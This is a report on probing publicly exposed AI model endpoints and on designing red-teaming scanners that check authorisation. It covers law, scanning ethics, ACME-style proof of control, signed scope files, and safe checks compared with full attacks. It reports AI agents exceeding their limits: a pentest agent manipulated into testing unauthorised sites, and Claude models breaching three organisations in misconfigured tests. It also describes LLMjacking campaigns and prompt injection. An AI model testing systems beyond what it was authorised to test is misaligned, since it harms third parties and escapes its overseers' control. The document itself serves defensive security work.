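A missing password is weaker evidence of permission when the owner didn't have to remove one, as is the case with Ollama. Ollama's ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but Xu and colleagues explain that the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a popular packaging system, open the port on every network interface. Tutorials also tell users to open the port so that they can connect from another computer. Anyone on the internet can then connect unless a firewall blocks them.

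Volunteers have repeatedly offered to add a password check to Ollama. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) traces how the maintainers turned them down, partly because they preferred users to put a separate program in front of Ollama to handle logins. This design is defensible, but it means an owner can end up with an open endpoint without ever deciding who should have access. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, told IT Brew that firms leave models open so employees can reach them easily, and probably don't know that attackers can find them.

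Other owners do want the public to use their endpoints. Marr found many open chatbots clearly meant for customer support. An owner who puts a chatbot on a furniture shop's website has invited the public to ask about furniture, but it would be a stretch to treat that as permission to send tens of thousands of adversarial prompts.

### From reading an index to calling a tool

Suppose an accounting firm runs an Ollama server that it believes only its staff can reach. A stranger could do several things to it, with very different consequences.

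The stranger might first look up the endpoint in a public index such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA. This does not harm the firm, since the index's operator has already connected to the endpoint, but copying the entry into a new public list could. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, the security firm Pillar Security found that exploitation attempts begin within hours of an endpoint appearing in scan results. Xu and colleagues therefore published only totals and kept the addresses private.

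Connecting to the server uses almost none of the firm's computing power, but the reply can reveal the program's version. A list of versions stays useful to attackers for a long time. Xu and colleagues looked at five known weaknesses and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses running an affected version were upgraded in place. Connecting to an MCP server is slightly more involved. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes taking candidates from FOFA and Shodan, then sending each a handshake request to confirm that it was an MCP server.

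The stranger can list the models with one more request. Listing them also takes very little computing, but a model's name may reveal a client or a project. Some servers also return the instructions the builder wrote for the model. SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts whose visible instructions removed the model's safety rules.

Sending a prompt is the first step in which the stranger uses the firm's model. The firm pays for the electricity, or pays another company if its endpoint passes prompts to a commercial model. Marr counted 518 models that gave access to well-known commercial systems in this way. One "Hello" costs the firm very little, but a full scan could keep its server busy for days while its staff wait.

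Even the reply to a "Hello" can reveal what a server is for. Some of the servers that Intruder greeted were clearly meant for sensitive medical data, and Marr writes that the team "couldn't morally explore any further". The greeting also doesn't reliably test authentication. A server that has already listed its models may fail to reply because it is overloaded, so the lack of a reply from the other 69% doesn't show that they had passwords.

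Reading stored conversations takes little computing power but can do far more harm. Ollama doesn't store messages, but chat programs connected to it often do. Intruder found conversations about a company's old server software and many private sexual chats. Even if the owner's carelessness counted as consent, it could not replace the consent of the people who wrote the messages.

Finally, the stranger might call a tool, which could send a message or delete a file. In Ollama, the tool-calling label means that a model can request a tool, but the program that sends the prompt normally supplies the tool and runs it. SentinelOne reports that more than 48% of the Ollama hosts it observed advertised tool calling, but it goes too far in treating them as systems that can take actions. MCP servers do offer tools directly, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a study that ran behavioural security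 tests on 640 live servers. Such tests need more justification than counting servers does, because a tester can't reliably tell from a tool's name what calling it will do.

Xu and colleagues stopped after listing models and versions. They sent no prompts, changed nothing and downloaded no models, but still measured how many endpoints were open, how long they stayed open and what software they ran. This weakens the argument that researchers need to send prompts just to count open endpoints.

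### Harmless words, unknown purpose

Even a researcher's innocent "Hello" can cause concern, because people looking for models to steal use the same wording. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* lists "hello" and "hi" among the prompts in current campaigns to map exposed models.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes one such campaign. From 28 December 2025, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions with the company's decoys in eleven days, asking for more than 73 different models. The most common prompt was "hi", sent 32,716 times, followed by "How many states are there in the United States?", sent 27,778 times. The senders also asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Didier Stevens, who volunteers for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw the question about states in his own decoy's logs. In *How many states are there in the United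 States?* (Stevens, 2026), he concluded that the senders wanted open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". Rudis added that models answer the question differently, so the reply helps identify which model is running.

GreyNoise could not infer a bad purpose from the prompts, so it relied on the history of the two IP addresses that sent them, which had been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities. This is good evidence but not proof, because different customers can use the same rented server. GreyNoise thought security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind another campaign, even though it involved tricking the company's decoys into contacting outside machines, which goes well beyond sending a greeting.

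Owners have good reason to be suspicious of either group. Pillar Security traced one operation to a marketplace that resold access to other people's models at discounts of 40 to 60%. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) reported that a decoy run by the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an attacking agent. The agent's operators wanted a stranger's model to plan and direct break-ins while the model's owner paid for the computing. The decoy never carried out the instructions, so the case shows what the operators intended but not how often they succeed.

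### The United States

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every machine on the internet. Congress did not define "without authorization", so the courts have had to decide what it means.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by looking up a number plate for money in a database he could use for his job. He was entitled to enter the database, even though his reason was improper. The majority described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it. An endpoint without a password seems to have its gate up, but a contract or policy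 might still close it, because the majority declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates.

A year later a federal appeals court applied the test to public web pages. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ was copying profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and LinkedIn had sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The court thought the Act probably did not apply to such pages, even after the letter. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction and binds only courts in the western states. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment against it of 500,000 dollars.

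An older case more closely resembles querying an open endpoint. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate discovered that an AT&T server would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right serial number. They collected about 114,000 addresses. Auernheimer was convicted and sentenced to 41 months in prison. He had served about a year when an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The judges noted that nobody had shown he got past a password or similar barrier, but they did not rule on whether his access was illegal.

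Someone who sends one greeting to an open model therefore has a respectable defence in the United States, though not a certain one. LinkedIn's servers were sending out pages that members had chosen to publish, whereas a model has to compute a new reply at the owner's expense, and the owner may not have meant to publish anything. A scanner that overwhelms a server, or makes an agent delete files, could also break another part of the Act. That part covers people who intentionally cause damage by sending commands, and a missing password does not give them permission to do so.

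The Justice Department's May 2022 policy on good-faith security research reduces the risk of federal prosecution. It covers access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results primarily to improve the security of that kind of system or its users. A careful count of open endpoints probably qualifies. An automated jailbreak scan of thousands of strangers' models is less likely to, because the harm is predictable and most owners will never see the results. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop owners from suing. An owner who sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the access.

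### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control access or has consent from someone who is. The prosecution does not have to show that the person bypassed a barrier. A tester's best defence for accessing an open endpoint would be implied consent or a genuine belief that the owner had consented.

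Implied consent has limits, as *DPP v Lennon* (2006) shows. A teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The High Court agreed that it ordinarily does, but held that this consent does not cover messages meant to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, the owner of a public chatbot could consent to questions from customers but not to a scan that stops customers from using it.

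The Act as passed in 1990 contains no defence for security research. The government began reviewing it in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that ministers were working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Such a defence would help people who look for flaws in order to report them, but it would not make an open endpoint count as general permission for access.

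EU Directive 2013/40 comes closest to treating an open endpoint as outside the criminal law. It requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" when the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access to an endpoint with no security measure falls outside that requirement. But national laws can be stricter, and the directive has a separate rule against seriously hindering a system that applies even if the system has no security measure. A scan can cross borders, so a tester may have to comply with more than one country's law.

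### Doubtful gates

Some endpoints are protected only by a key that anyone can look up. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies put in front of several paid models, has an example administrator key in its setup instructions. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security firm, found that 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted this key. A court would probably still treat the key as a restriction on access. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros for entering a database with a password that he had found in readable form in a company's software.

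Registration is a harder case. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that the news site Cybernews found over 2,000 Open WebUI servers on which anyone could create an account. Someone who registers receives a password through the owner's process, but the owner may have wanted new users or simply left the setting on.

The Supreme Court's unanswered question about what counts as a gate matters much more for language models. A builder might tell a chatbot, in ordinary English, not to show one customer another customer's order. If a prompt injection gets around that instruction, a prosecutor could argue that the instruction was a gate. The defence could answer that it was only a request to an unreliable program, and that a real gate would have checked who was asking. Either argument could win, so a scanner's designer should not expose users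 to that legal risk.

### Whether the rules for packets work for prompts

Computer scientists have scanned the internet for years without asking each owner, and have developed norms for doing it considerately. In 2013, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman released ZMap, which can scan the public IPv4 address space in under an hour. They advised users to coordinate with their own network's administrators, explain who is scanning and why, offer a simple way to opt out, scan no more than the research needs, and spread the traffic out. They also told users not to exploit vulnerabilities or access protected resources. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, gives broader principles for research on computer networks: respect for persons, a favourable balance of benefits over harms, justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

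These norms suit packets because one packet does almost nothing to a machine, but they suit prompts less well. Researchers can still identify themselves, for instance with an explanatory web page at the address they scan from or a contact address in the prompt. An attacker can write the same contact line, though, so an owner has little reason to believe it.

Opting out also works less well. The ZMap team excluded about 0.1% of the public address space after receiving objections, which is a small burden for both sides. But an owner can object only after noticing the scan, and someone who doesn't know an endpoint is open probably isn't reading its logs. By the time an objection arrives, the model may have written pages of forbidden text. Spreading the prompts over a month would keep the server usable but wouldn't lower the total bill.

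The strongest argument for scanning without permission is that criminals already do it, and owners are better off hearing about a weakness from a researcher. That justifies looking for open endpoints but does little to justify running jailbreak probes on them. If an accounting firm has left its server open by mistake, it needs to know that the server is open. A score for resistance to role-play attacks is of almost no use until the firm has closed the port.

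It can also be hard to identify the owners to notify. Hou and colleagues found that more than 210,000 of the services in their study had no valid domain name, and SentinelOne could not classify the networks of 16 to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. A tester who can't identify an owner can't ask for permission, which seems a good reason to go no further than counting endpoints.

### AIMap's dividing line

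AIMap, a free tool by Aashiq Ramachandran of the security firm Bishop Fox, can both search the internet and attack what it finds, but it keeps the two separate. According to Help Net Security's *AIMap*, the discovery part sends 32 ready-made queries to Shodan. A second part contacts each candidate to identify its software, and AIMap gives the result a risk score from 0 to 10. Both parts are read-only. The attack modules, which cover prompt injection, tool misuse and model extraction, run only after the operator has switched them on and explicitly confirmed the target.

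AIMap also distinguishes reachable endpoints from open ones. It requests a standard path, such as the one that lists models, and reads the status code. A code of 200 means that the server answered without requiring credentials, while 401 or 403 indicates access control. It cannot yet detect a server that protects one path and leaves another open. In a demonstration, it found nearly 2,000 live endpoints, 91% of them without authentication.

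This division is sensible, and other scanners could copy it. A scanner should report a status code of 200 as a finding, but should never start an attack on that basis alone. Read-only scanning can still do harm. AIMap's identification step looks for leaked system prompts, and its scores effectively rank strangers' systems by how attractive they are to attack, so the results need as much protection as a hit log. The confirmation step guards against mistakes such as scanning the wrong address, but it does little against a dishonest operator, who can confirm somebody else's server as easily as their own.

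## How can a scanner check that its target is authorised?

A scanner can check that its user controls the target's name, that someone has signed a permission for the scan, and that its own requests stay within that permission. It can't check that the signer had the right to give permission, or restrain a dishonest user who runs it on their own computer and can change its code. Most of the controls below therefore keep honest testers from scanning the wrong system, and only some hinder an attacker.

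### Warnings, confirmations and lists

The simplest control is a notice about what users may scan. Bishop Fox's *Meet AIMap* makes operators responsible for confirming that they own the target or have explicit written permission to test it. OpenAI has a similar rule for its managed red-teaming service, whose customers may submit only assets they own or have express authorisation to test. A notice helps users who didn't know they needed permission and makes it harder for others to claim ignorance later, but it doesn't prevent someone from scanning the wrong target by mistyping an address.

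A typed confirmation is a little stronger. The scanner prints the target's name and waits for the user to retype it, which gives them a chance to notice that the command still contains the target from an earlier scan. However, people soon learn to type the name without reading it, and a script can supply it for them. Confirmation also doesn't help when the user is mistaken about who owns the host.

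The scanner can automatically check each address against a list of allowed hosts, which the testers write once from the contract, and refuse any address that isn't on it. This catches typing errors and keeps the scan from moving to another host. But an entry can be wrong from the start, and a name on the list may later lead to a different machine. The person running the scan can usually edit the list as well.

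### Proof of control

With a list, the scanner still relies on the tester's word. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, have to check that anyone requesting a certificate for a domain name controls that name. *RFC 8555* (Barnes et al., 2019) defines ACME, a protocol that automates this check.

The applicant first creates an account key. They keep its private half and send the public half to the authority, which replies with a token, a random string too long to guess. The applicant joins the token to a fingerprint of the public half:

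key authorisation = token + "." + fingerprint(account key)

The applicant can put this string in a file on the web server for that name, at a fixed path that ends in the token, and the authority fetches the file. Alternatively, they can use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. They compute a hash of the string, a short code that changes if the string changes, and publish it in a TXT record, which attaches free text to a name. The authority looks up the record and compares it with its own hash of the string.

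The fingerprint prevents a relay by making the answer valid only for the owner's key. Without it, someone between the owner and the authority could apply under their own key, pass the token on to the owner, and get credit for the owner's answer.

A scanner can guard against both mistyped addresses and unauthorised users by requiring proof that the user controls the target domain. A user who enters a bank's address, for example, can't publish a record in the bank's DNS. AWS's AI penetration-testing agent, AWS Security Agent, tests only domains that the customer has verified, normally with a DNS TXT record or a file on the web server, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*.

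Barnes et al. describe several ways to defeat the check. Someone who can insert false DNS records can pass either challenge. If ordinary users of a web server can write to the folder for challenge files, any of them can claim the whole host name. Some websites redirect requests for unknown pages to another domain, whose owner can then answer for the website. A hosting company that runs a customer's DNS or web server can always answer for the customer, and no protocol can prevent that. Barnes et al. recommend checking from several points on the network, which makes answers harder to fake. The protocol's designers also withdrew two early challenge types that proved insecure in some cases.

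A company that offers scanning as a hosted service needs to guard against misuse of this check. Its server fetches the file before confirming who controls the name, so anyone can make it send a request to an address of their choice. Barnes et al. advise authorities to send such requests only to the public internet, so that nobody can use them to reach the authority's internal network.

Proving control of a domain name doesn't prove a right to consent to testing for everyone whose systems are behind it. Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, from a company that sells automated security tests, treats verification as both proof of control and a step that "authorizes Pensar to perform security testing". But a contractor who manages a retailer's DNS could publish the verification record without asking anyone, and even the retailer's chief executive couldn't use it to consent on behalf of the company that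 supplies the model. Certificate authorities may also need to check more than control. Barnes et al. give the example of checking whether the applicant has accepted the authority's agreement.

### A signed scope file

Proof of control also leaves open which probes the testers may run, when, and how many requests they may send. A written authorisation settles these points, but a scanner can't interpret a contract. A scope file contains the same limits in a form that a program can enforce. Suppose the furniture retailer has built a test copy of its support chatbot, and a security firm is going to scan it for a week:

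```
authorisation   2026-117
signer          head of IT, public key attached
testers' key    fingerprint 7c1f...
target          https://chat-test.retailer.example/api/chat
address         203.0.113.20
model           Claude, provider's permission attached
probes          encoding, dan, promptinject
valid           2 Nov 2026 09:00 to 6 Nov 2026 17:00 UTC
requests        12,000 in total, at most 4 at once
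```

The head of IT signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. If a tester alters 6 November to 6 December, the signature is no longer valid. The fingerprint of the testers' own key stops anyone else from using a copy of the file.

A valid signature doesn't prove who made it. A tester could write the file, generate a fresh key, sign with it and label it as the retailer's. One remedy is to adapt the ACME formula, with the scope file in place of the account key:

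record = hash(token + "." + hash(scope file))

The retailer publishes this value in its DNS. The value matches only one version of the file, so the DNS record ties the domain name to the agreed limits and to the signer's key. This is a design suggestion, not an existing standard.

A signed scope file prevents scans from running past the agreed dates or exceeding the agreed volume, and it settles later arguments about what the parties agreed. It fails if the scanner doesn't read it, if someone steals the signing key, or if the signer, such as a head of IT, never had the authority to sign.

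### Limits at the network boundary

Network limits don't depend on the scanner's code. The testers run the scanner on a machine whose firewall allows connections only to the target and to other services the scan needs, such as a hosted model that judges the replies. If a bug or a forgotten setting directs the scanner to someone else's endpoint, the firewall blocks the connection before any jailbreak prompt is sent.

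Some scanners accept custom connectors. Promptfoo's *Getting started*, for example, explains that users can connect to a target through a Python script or any other executable program. A list of allowed hosts inside promptfoo couldn't control where such a script or program sends the prompt, but a firewall could.

Testers can also use a proxy, which forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. garak's connector for web addresses accepts proxy settings, so garak needs no changes. When the connection is encrypted, the proxy can normally read the host name but not the prompt, so it can restrict a scan to one host but can't block a forbidden probe. Whoever administers the machine can remove the proxy or the firewall, so it helps if that person isn't under pressure to finish the scan.

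Network limits matter most when the scanner is an AI agent that chooses its next step. In *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets*, published by the security research firm IANS in 2026, IANS adviser George Gerchow recommends placing controls "outside the model, where it cannot talk its way past them."

### The check, step by step

A scanner can combine these controls into one procedure that runs before and during every scan. The procedure goes as follows for the retailer's test chatbot on the morning of Monday 2 November.

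1. The scanner loads the scope file and compares the target in it with the address that the tester typed. They match. If they didn't, the scan would end before any request left the machine.
2. It verifies the signature and confirms that the tester's machine holds the private half of the testers' key. Then it compares the time with the dates. It is 09:10 UTC, so the permission has been valid for ten minutes.
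3. It looks up the TXT record for chat-test.retailer.example, computes the hash from the token and the scope file, and finds that the two agree. The retailer's DNS therefore vouches for this file.
4. It resolves the name to a network address, gets 203.0.113.20 and finds the same address in the file. From now on it connects only there, and it still checks the server's certificate for the name. It also fetches a copy of the hash from a file on that server, because a DNS record proves control of the name but not of the machine that answers.
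5. It starts the permitted probes with automatic redirects switched off. When a reply redirects it elsewhere, it compares the new address with the scope file and follows only if the file includes that address.
6. Every five minutes it repeats the DNS lookup and fetches the file again. If either has changed or disappeared, it stops.
7. It counts each request before sending it, and stops at 12,000. Retries count too. garak by default retries a request when the server replies with code 429, "too many requests", so a budget that counted only prompts would be too generous. If garak sends each prompt ten times, this budget covers 1,200 prompts at most.
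8. It writes a log entry for every request and every refusal, with the time, the host, the network address and the probe.

The rechecks let the retailer stop a scan that is causing trouble, even if nobody at the security firm answers the phone, by deleting either the DNS record or the file on the web server. Deleting the file works within about five minutes, because the scanner fetches a new copy at each recheck. Deleting the DNS record could take almost ten, because the sample record in *RFC 8555* lets other machines reuse an old answer for 300 seconds and the scanner rechecks only every five minutes. With four requests at once and two seconds per reply, the scanner could send up to 1,200 more requests in that time. *RFC 8555* recommends that applicants remove the record or file once the authority has finished its check, but a scan needs both to stay in place until it ends.

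The testers who write the log should not be able to alter it unnoticed. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes. The testers could still rewrite the whole log, so they should send the latest hash to the retailer every evening. The log can record a fingerprint of each prompt, with the text kept in the scan report, so that the log doesn't become another collection of attacks to guard.

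On Wednesday a developer at the retailer changes the test chatbot so that it hands difficult questions to the help-desk firm's own assistant. The scanner's next prompt returns a 307 redirect, an instruction to resend the same request to assist.helpdesk.example. Following it would deliver a jailbreak to a company that never agreed to a test. The host isn't in the scope file, so the scanner sends nothing to it, logs the refusal and stops. The tester can't override this by typing "yes". They need a new scope file, which the retailer can't supply alone because the host belongs to the help-desk firm.

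The refusal works only because the redirect passes through the scanner. If the retailer's server had forwarded the question itself, the scanner would have received an ordinary reply and carried on.

### Where control of a name is not enough

A gateway forwards prompts to another firm's model, and it may switch to a different model when the first is busy. The gateway's operator can pass every check on its name without having asked the model provider for permission. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, forbids its customers to red-team them without prior approval. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* explains that most model and provider terms do not support red-teaming, and warns that customers who go ahead anyway may face bans from providers.

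That is why the retailer's scope file includes the model and the provider's permission. The scanner can block jailbreak probes if that permission is missing. Many endpoints also include the model's name in each reply, so the scanner can stop if the name changes. However, the gateway supplies that name, so this check can detect a changed setting but not a false model name.

With shared hosting, the sub-domains of one domain can belong to different people. Suppose a company gives each of its customers a chatbot on a separate sub-domain, such as anna.bots.example for a customer called Anna. In AWS Security Agent, a customer who verifies a domain by DNS record or hosted file may test all of its sub-domains without further proof. This saves work for a retailer that owns all its sub-domains, but it would let the chatbot company scan Anna's chatbot without her knowledge. *Fair use*, from the small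 scanning company Pentify, is stricter. It requires users to verify every host name, with no exceptions, and forbids them to scan another company's shared platform even if they have an account on it.

Many customers' sites can share one network address, so the scanner has to send the exact host name from the scope file with every request, even when the address is fixed. The type of connection can also matter on a shared server. Barnes et al. require certificate authorities to fetch the challenge file over unencrypted HTTP, because many web servers have one customer's site answer encrypted requests by default, which is easy to overlook. AWS fetches its file over an encrypted connection, but it tells owners of public sites to have a valid certificate first, which should largely remove the risk.

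A company can also point its own domain name at another company's server. Many help-desk services let a customer use an address such as support.retailer.example. The retailer controls that name's DNS and could publish any record the scanner required, but the scanner's prompts would go to the help-desk firm's server. The retailer probably can't put a file there, so the scan would correctly fail at step 4.

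DNS records can change after a successful check, too. IANS reported in July 2026 that the researcher Richard Fan had manipulated DNS records to get AWS Security Agent to test websites he did not control. IANS's advisers recommend confirming ownership again before every target and every action. A DNS lookup before each new connection adds almost no work, but fetching the file before each of 12,000 prompts would add 12,000 requests to the retailer's server, so fetching it every few minutes seems a fair compromise. Pentify reuses a successful verification for 30 days, which is long enough for a company to sell a domain name or move its chatbot.

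By default, garak requires a valid certificate, which offers some protection against scanning the wrong machine. If chat-test.retailer.example began pointing to a stranger's machine, that machine would normally have no certificate for the name, and garak would fail to connect. Test systems often lack proper certificates, though, and a tester who turns the check off to get the scan running loses this protection.

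Agents are the hardest case, because a prompt can set off actions that the scanner can't detect. If the retailer's chatbot can open links, an injection that contains a link may make the retailer's server contact a third party's website. The testers' firewall can't block this traffic because it starts inside the retailer's network. The retailer has to restrict the chatbot's outgoing connections itself, and the testers should use only links to a host they own.

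When the scanner is an agent, testers can limit which services it connects to, but a firewall can't distinguish between permitted and forbidden uses of the same connection. AWS's *Enable penetration test* describes a list of outside services that AWS Security Agent may contact but should not test, such as Okta, which handles logins, and Stripe, which handles payments. The agent needs these services because, for example, it can't test much of an online shop without logging in. But a login and an attack on the login page both go to Okta, so a firewall that allows one allows the other. Unless another program inspects the content of the agent's requests, testers have to rely on the agent not to attack Okta.

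### What existing tools enforce

The best-known open-source scanners rely entirely on the user to make sure a scan is authorised. garak needs only a target to start, and it runs all its probes unless the user selects some. Its web connector has no setting for permission or scope.

Similarly, PyRIT's web connector sends each prompt to whatever host the user's request contains, as Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.http_target.http_target* shows. It follows redirects automatically and limits the number of requests per minute only if the user sets a limit. Microsoft's *HTTP Target* includes an example in which the user captures a request from their own browser, with the cookies that keep them logged in, and pastes it into PyRIT. A login is poor evidence that the tester has permission to attack the target, because every customer of a public chatbot may have an account.

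The settings in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* cover the target, its purpose, the kinds of attack and the number of tests, but not who authorised them. Promptfoo could check the scope at the point where it already checks message length. Users can cap the length of messages, and if a prompt still exceeds the cap, the program fails the test before contacting the target. It could also fail the test when the target isn't listed in a scope file. Users could record an authorisation number in the tags attached to a run, but Promptfoo would store it without checking it.

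Hosted scanners for ordinary web applications go further. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, has released a test version of a scanner for APIs, the interfaces through which programs talk to each other. *Active defense* (Cosgrove, Povel and Reddig) says the scanner is available first to customers of API Shield, an existing Cloudflare security product. The customer uploads a description of the API and supplies login credentials, which Cloudflare uses to plan the scan. Cloudflare presents this mainly as a convenience, but it is also a fairly good authorisation check, because a company whose traffic already runs through Cloudflare has shown continuing control of its site, whereas a token shows control at one moment.

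| Tool | What the user must provide before an attack | What limits the scan while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| garak | A target, and a key if the target needs one | The user's choice of probes; no scope check |
| PyRIT | A web request with the host and any login | An optional limit per minute; the web connector follows redirects |
| promptfoo | A target and a choice of attacks | Optional limits such as message length; no setting for permission |
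| AIMap | A decision to switch on attacks, and confirmation of the target | The operator's own judgement |
| Cloudflare's scanner | An API Shield account, credentials and a description of the API | The scan plan, which Cloudflare builds from the description |
| AWS Security Agent | Proof of control, or a manual exception from AWS | The verified domains, with a separate list of services to contact but not test |

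The comparison is a little unfair to the open-source scanners, because people often use them on targets for which proof of control makes no sense. A model on the tester's own laptop has no public name, nor do many of the company's internal systems, and an outside service couldn't fetch a file from them anyway. Palo Alto Networks' *Targets* describes "Network Channels" through which its commercial scanner of AI systems reaches such private endpoints. Setting up a channel presumably requires access to the private network, so it demonstrates control about as well as a DNS record would.

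### Anyone can delete the check

The main objection to putting authorisation checks in an open-source scanner is that users can remove them. garak's Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify the program and distribute the result, and a programmer could remove one check in a few minutes. An attacker could also write a new scanner, and Bishop Fox claims that building something like AIMap now takes an afternoon. A check in a local scanner is therefore almost useless against deliberate misuse, though it may delay someone with no programming skill until somebody else publishes a copy without it.

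An authorisation check is still useful for honest testers, who don't want to delete it but do make mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Specialists set up such evaluations, so a scanner shouldn't rely on its users' expertise to keep it within scope.

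Deleting the check is also a deliberate act, which could make it harder for a defendant under Britain's Computer Misuse Act to claim an honest belief that the owner had consented. The deletion is weak evidence by itself, because a tester may have removed the check to scan an internal system that couldn't pass it.

A check that blocks developers from testing a model on their own laptops will annoy them, and they will learn to leave it switched off. The scanner could exempt addresses on the user's own machine, though it should warn that a local gateway may still forward prompts to a paid model. For other targets without a public name, it could accept a signed scope file alone. An override should apply to one scan only, and the log should record the tester's reason for it.

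Users may also read too much into a successful check. A tester who sees "authorised" may stop asking about the model provider or the help-desk firm. The message should state exactly what the scanner has established, for example that the tester controls chat-test.retailer.example and that the scope file expires on Friday at 17:00.

Users can't edit a hosted scanner's code, so the service can require proof of control from everyone and keep a log that customers can't rewrite. Pentify keeps its log for at least 24 months. Fan concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorised AI-driven tests, and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards.

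AWS lets a customer who has permission but can't complete the verification ask its support staff for manual approval, with an explanation of why they may test the endpoint. This is reasonable for a security firm whose client won't change its DNS records during a busy season. However, an AWS employee then has to judge the explanation, and a signed scope file would give them firmer evidence. An attacker whom AWS turns away can still download garak and run the attack from other machines, so the check only prevents the use of AWS's own.

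## How can a probe show a weakness without carrying a working attack?

A probe can often show a weakness by getting the target to do something harmless that it would do only if an attack had succeeded, such as printing a random code. This removes the attack's harmful result, but not necessarily its method. If the probe has to get past a model's defences before the code appears, anyone can turn it into a working attack by replacing the request for the code with a harmful one.

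The word "detector" is confusing here because it often means a tool that only reveals a weakness in debates about releasing attack tools, but in a scanner it means the component that scores replies, including replies to very harmful prompts. "Check" is a clearer word for a test that shows a weakness without making harmful use of it. A weaponised attack is the other extreme, a technique packaged so that someone without skill can obtain harmful output or actions from a target.

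### Where older scanners draw the line

Older security tools also separate checks from attacks, but they don't all use the same criteria. Nmap sorts its scripts by what they might do to the machine. According to Nmap's *Usage and Examples*, a "safe" script isn't designed to crash a service, use a lot of bandwidth or exploit a security hole. Nearly all other scripts count as "intrusive", including any that an administrator would probably take for an attack.

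Nmap's maintainers consider intrusiveness, along with speed, privacy and reliability, when they choose which scripts run by default. They leave out scripts that are often wrong, because those could mislead casual users. The default set still includes a few mildly intrusive scripts, so the maintainers warn users not to run it against a network without permission.

Nessus, Tenable's commercial scanner, has a setting called safe checks, which Tenable's *Advanced Scan Settings* lists as on by default. With it on, Nessus can still read banners, the short texts in which programs give their name and version, but doesn't try out any vulnerability. Tenable's *Scan Policy Options* describes this as less reliable than a full probe but less likely to harm the target. A banner can mislead because software distributors sometimes fix a flaw without changing the version number, so a fixed server still looks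 vulnerable.

Testers can't confirm some flaws without causing the damage. Tenable explains in an undated post, *Understanding the Nessus Safe Checks Option*, that its staff still write tests for these flaws but mark them unsafe, so they run only when the user turns safe checks off. Tenable recommends turning safe checks off for equipment that isn't in service yet, or on a separate test network.

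Many attack modules in Metasploit have a check command that tests the target before the attack and returns one of several codes. "Appears" means that the evidence is indirect, such as a version number. The check can return "Vulnerable" only if it uses the flaw and obtains hard evidence, such as the output of a command. One example in Metasploit's guide tests for Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command interpreter. The check uses the flaw to make the machine print five random characters, then looks for them in the output. This does not harm the machine, and the characters are very unlikely to appear by accident.

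By Nmap's definition this test would not be safe, because it exploits a security hole. Nmap lists its own Shellshock script under "exploit". Metasploit classifies a test by what it does once it gets in, while Nmap classifies it partly by how it gets in. A scanner for language models needs to track both, because a prompt with a harmless result may still contain a method that an attacker could reuse.

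### The EICAR test file

Antivirus customers have long wanted to check that their software is working, and some ask for real viruses to test it with. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, published by the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Researchers instead agreed on a harmless file of 68 printable characters that antivirus programs treat as if it were a virus. Running the file only displays a short message containing its name.

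*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), from the industry body AMTSO, describes the file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. A program could recognise the 68 characters and miss every real virus, so passing the test doesn't show how well the program detects viruses.

garak has a probe that tries to make the target write the EICAR characters, and two more for similar strings that test spam and phishing filters. A hit suggests that nothing is scanning the target's output for dangerous content. The maintainers leave these probes off by default, and note that the EICAR probe applies only to targets that are expected to scan for viruses. A hit on a furniture shop's chatbot, for example, would mean very little. NeuralTrust's *Signature evaluators*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, describes probes that use the same three strings.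 They include the string in the prompt, so a target fails simply by repeating it.

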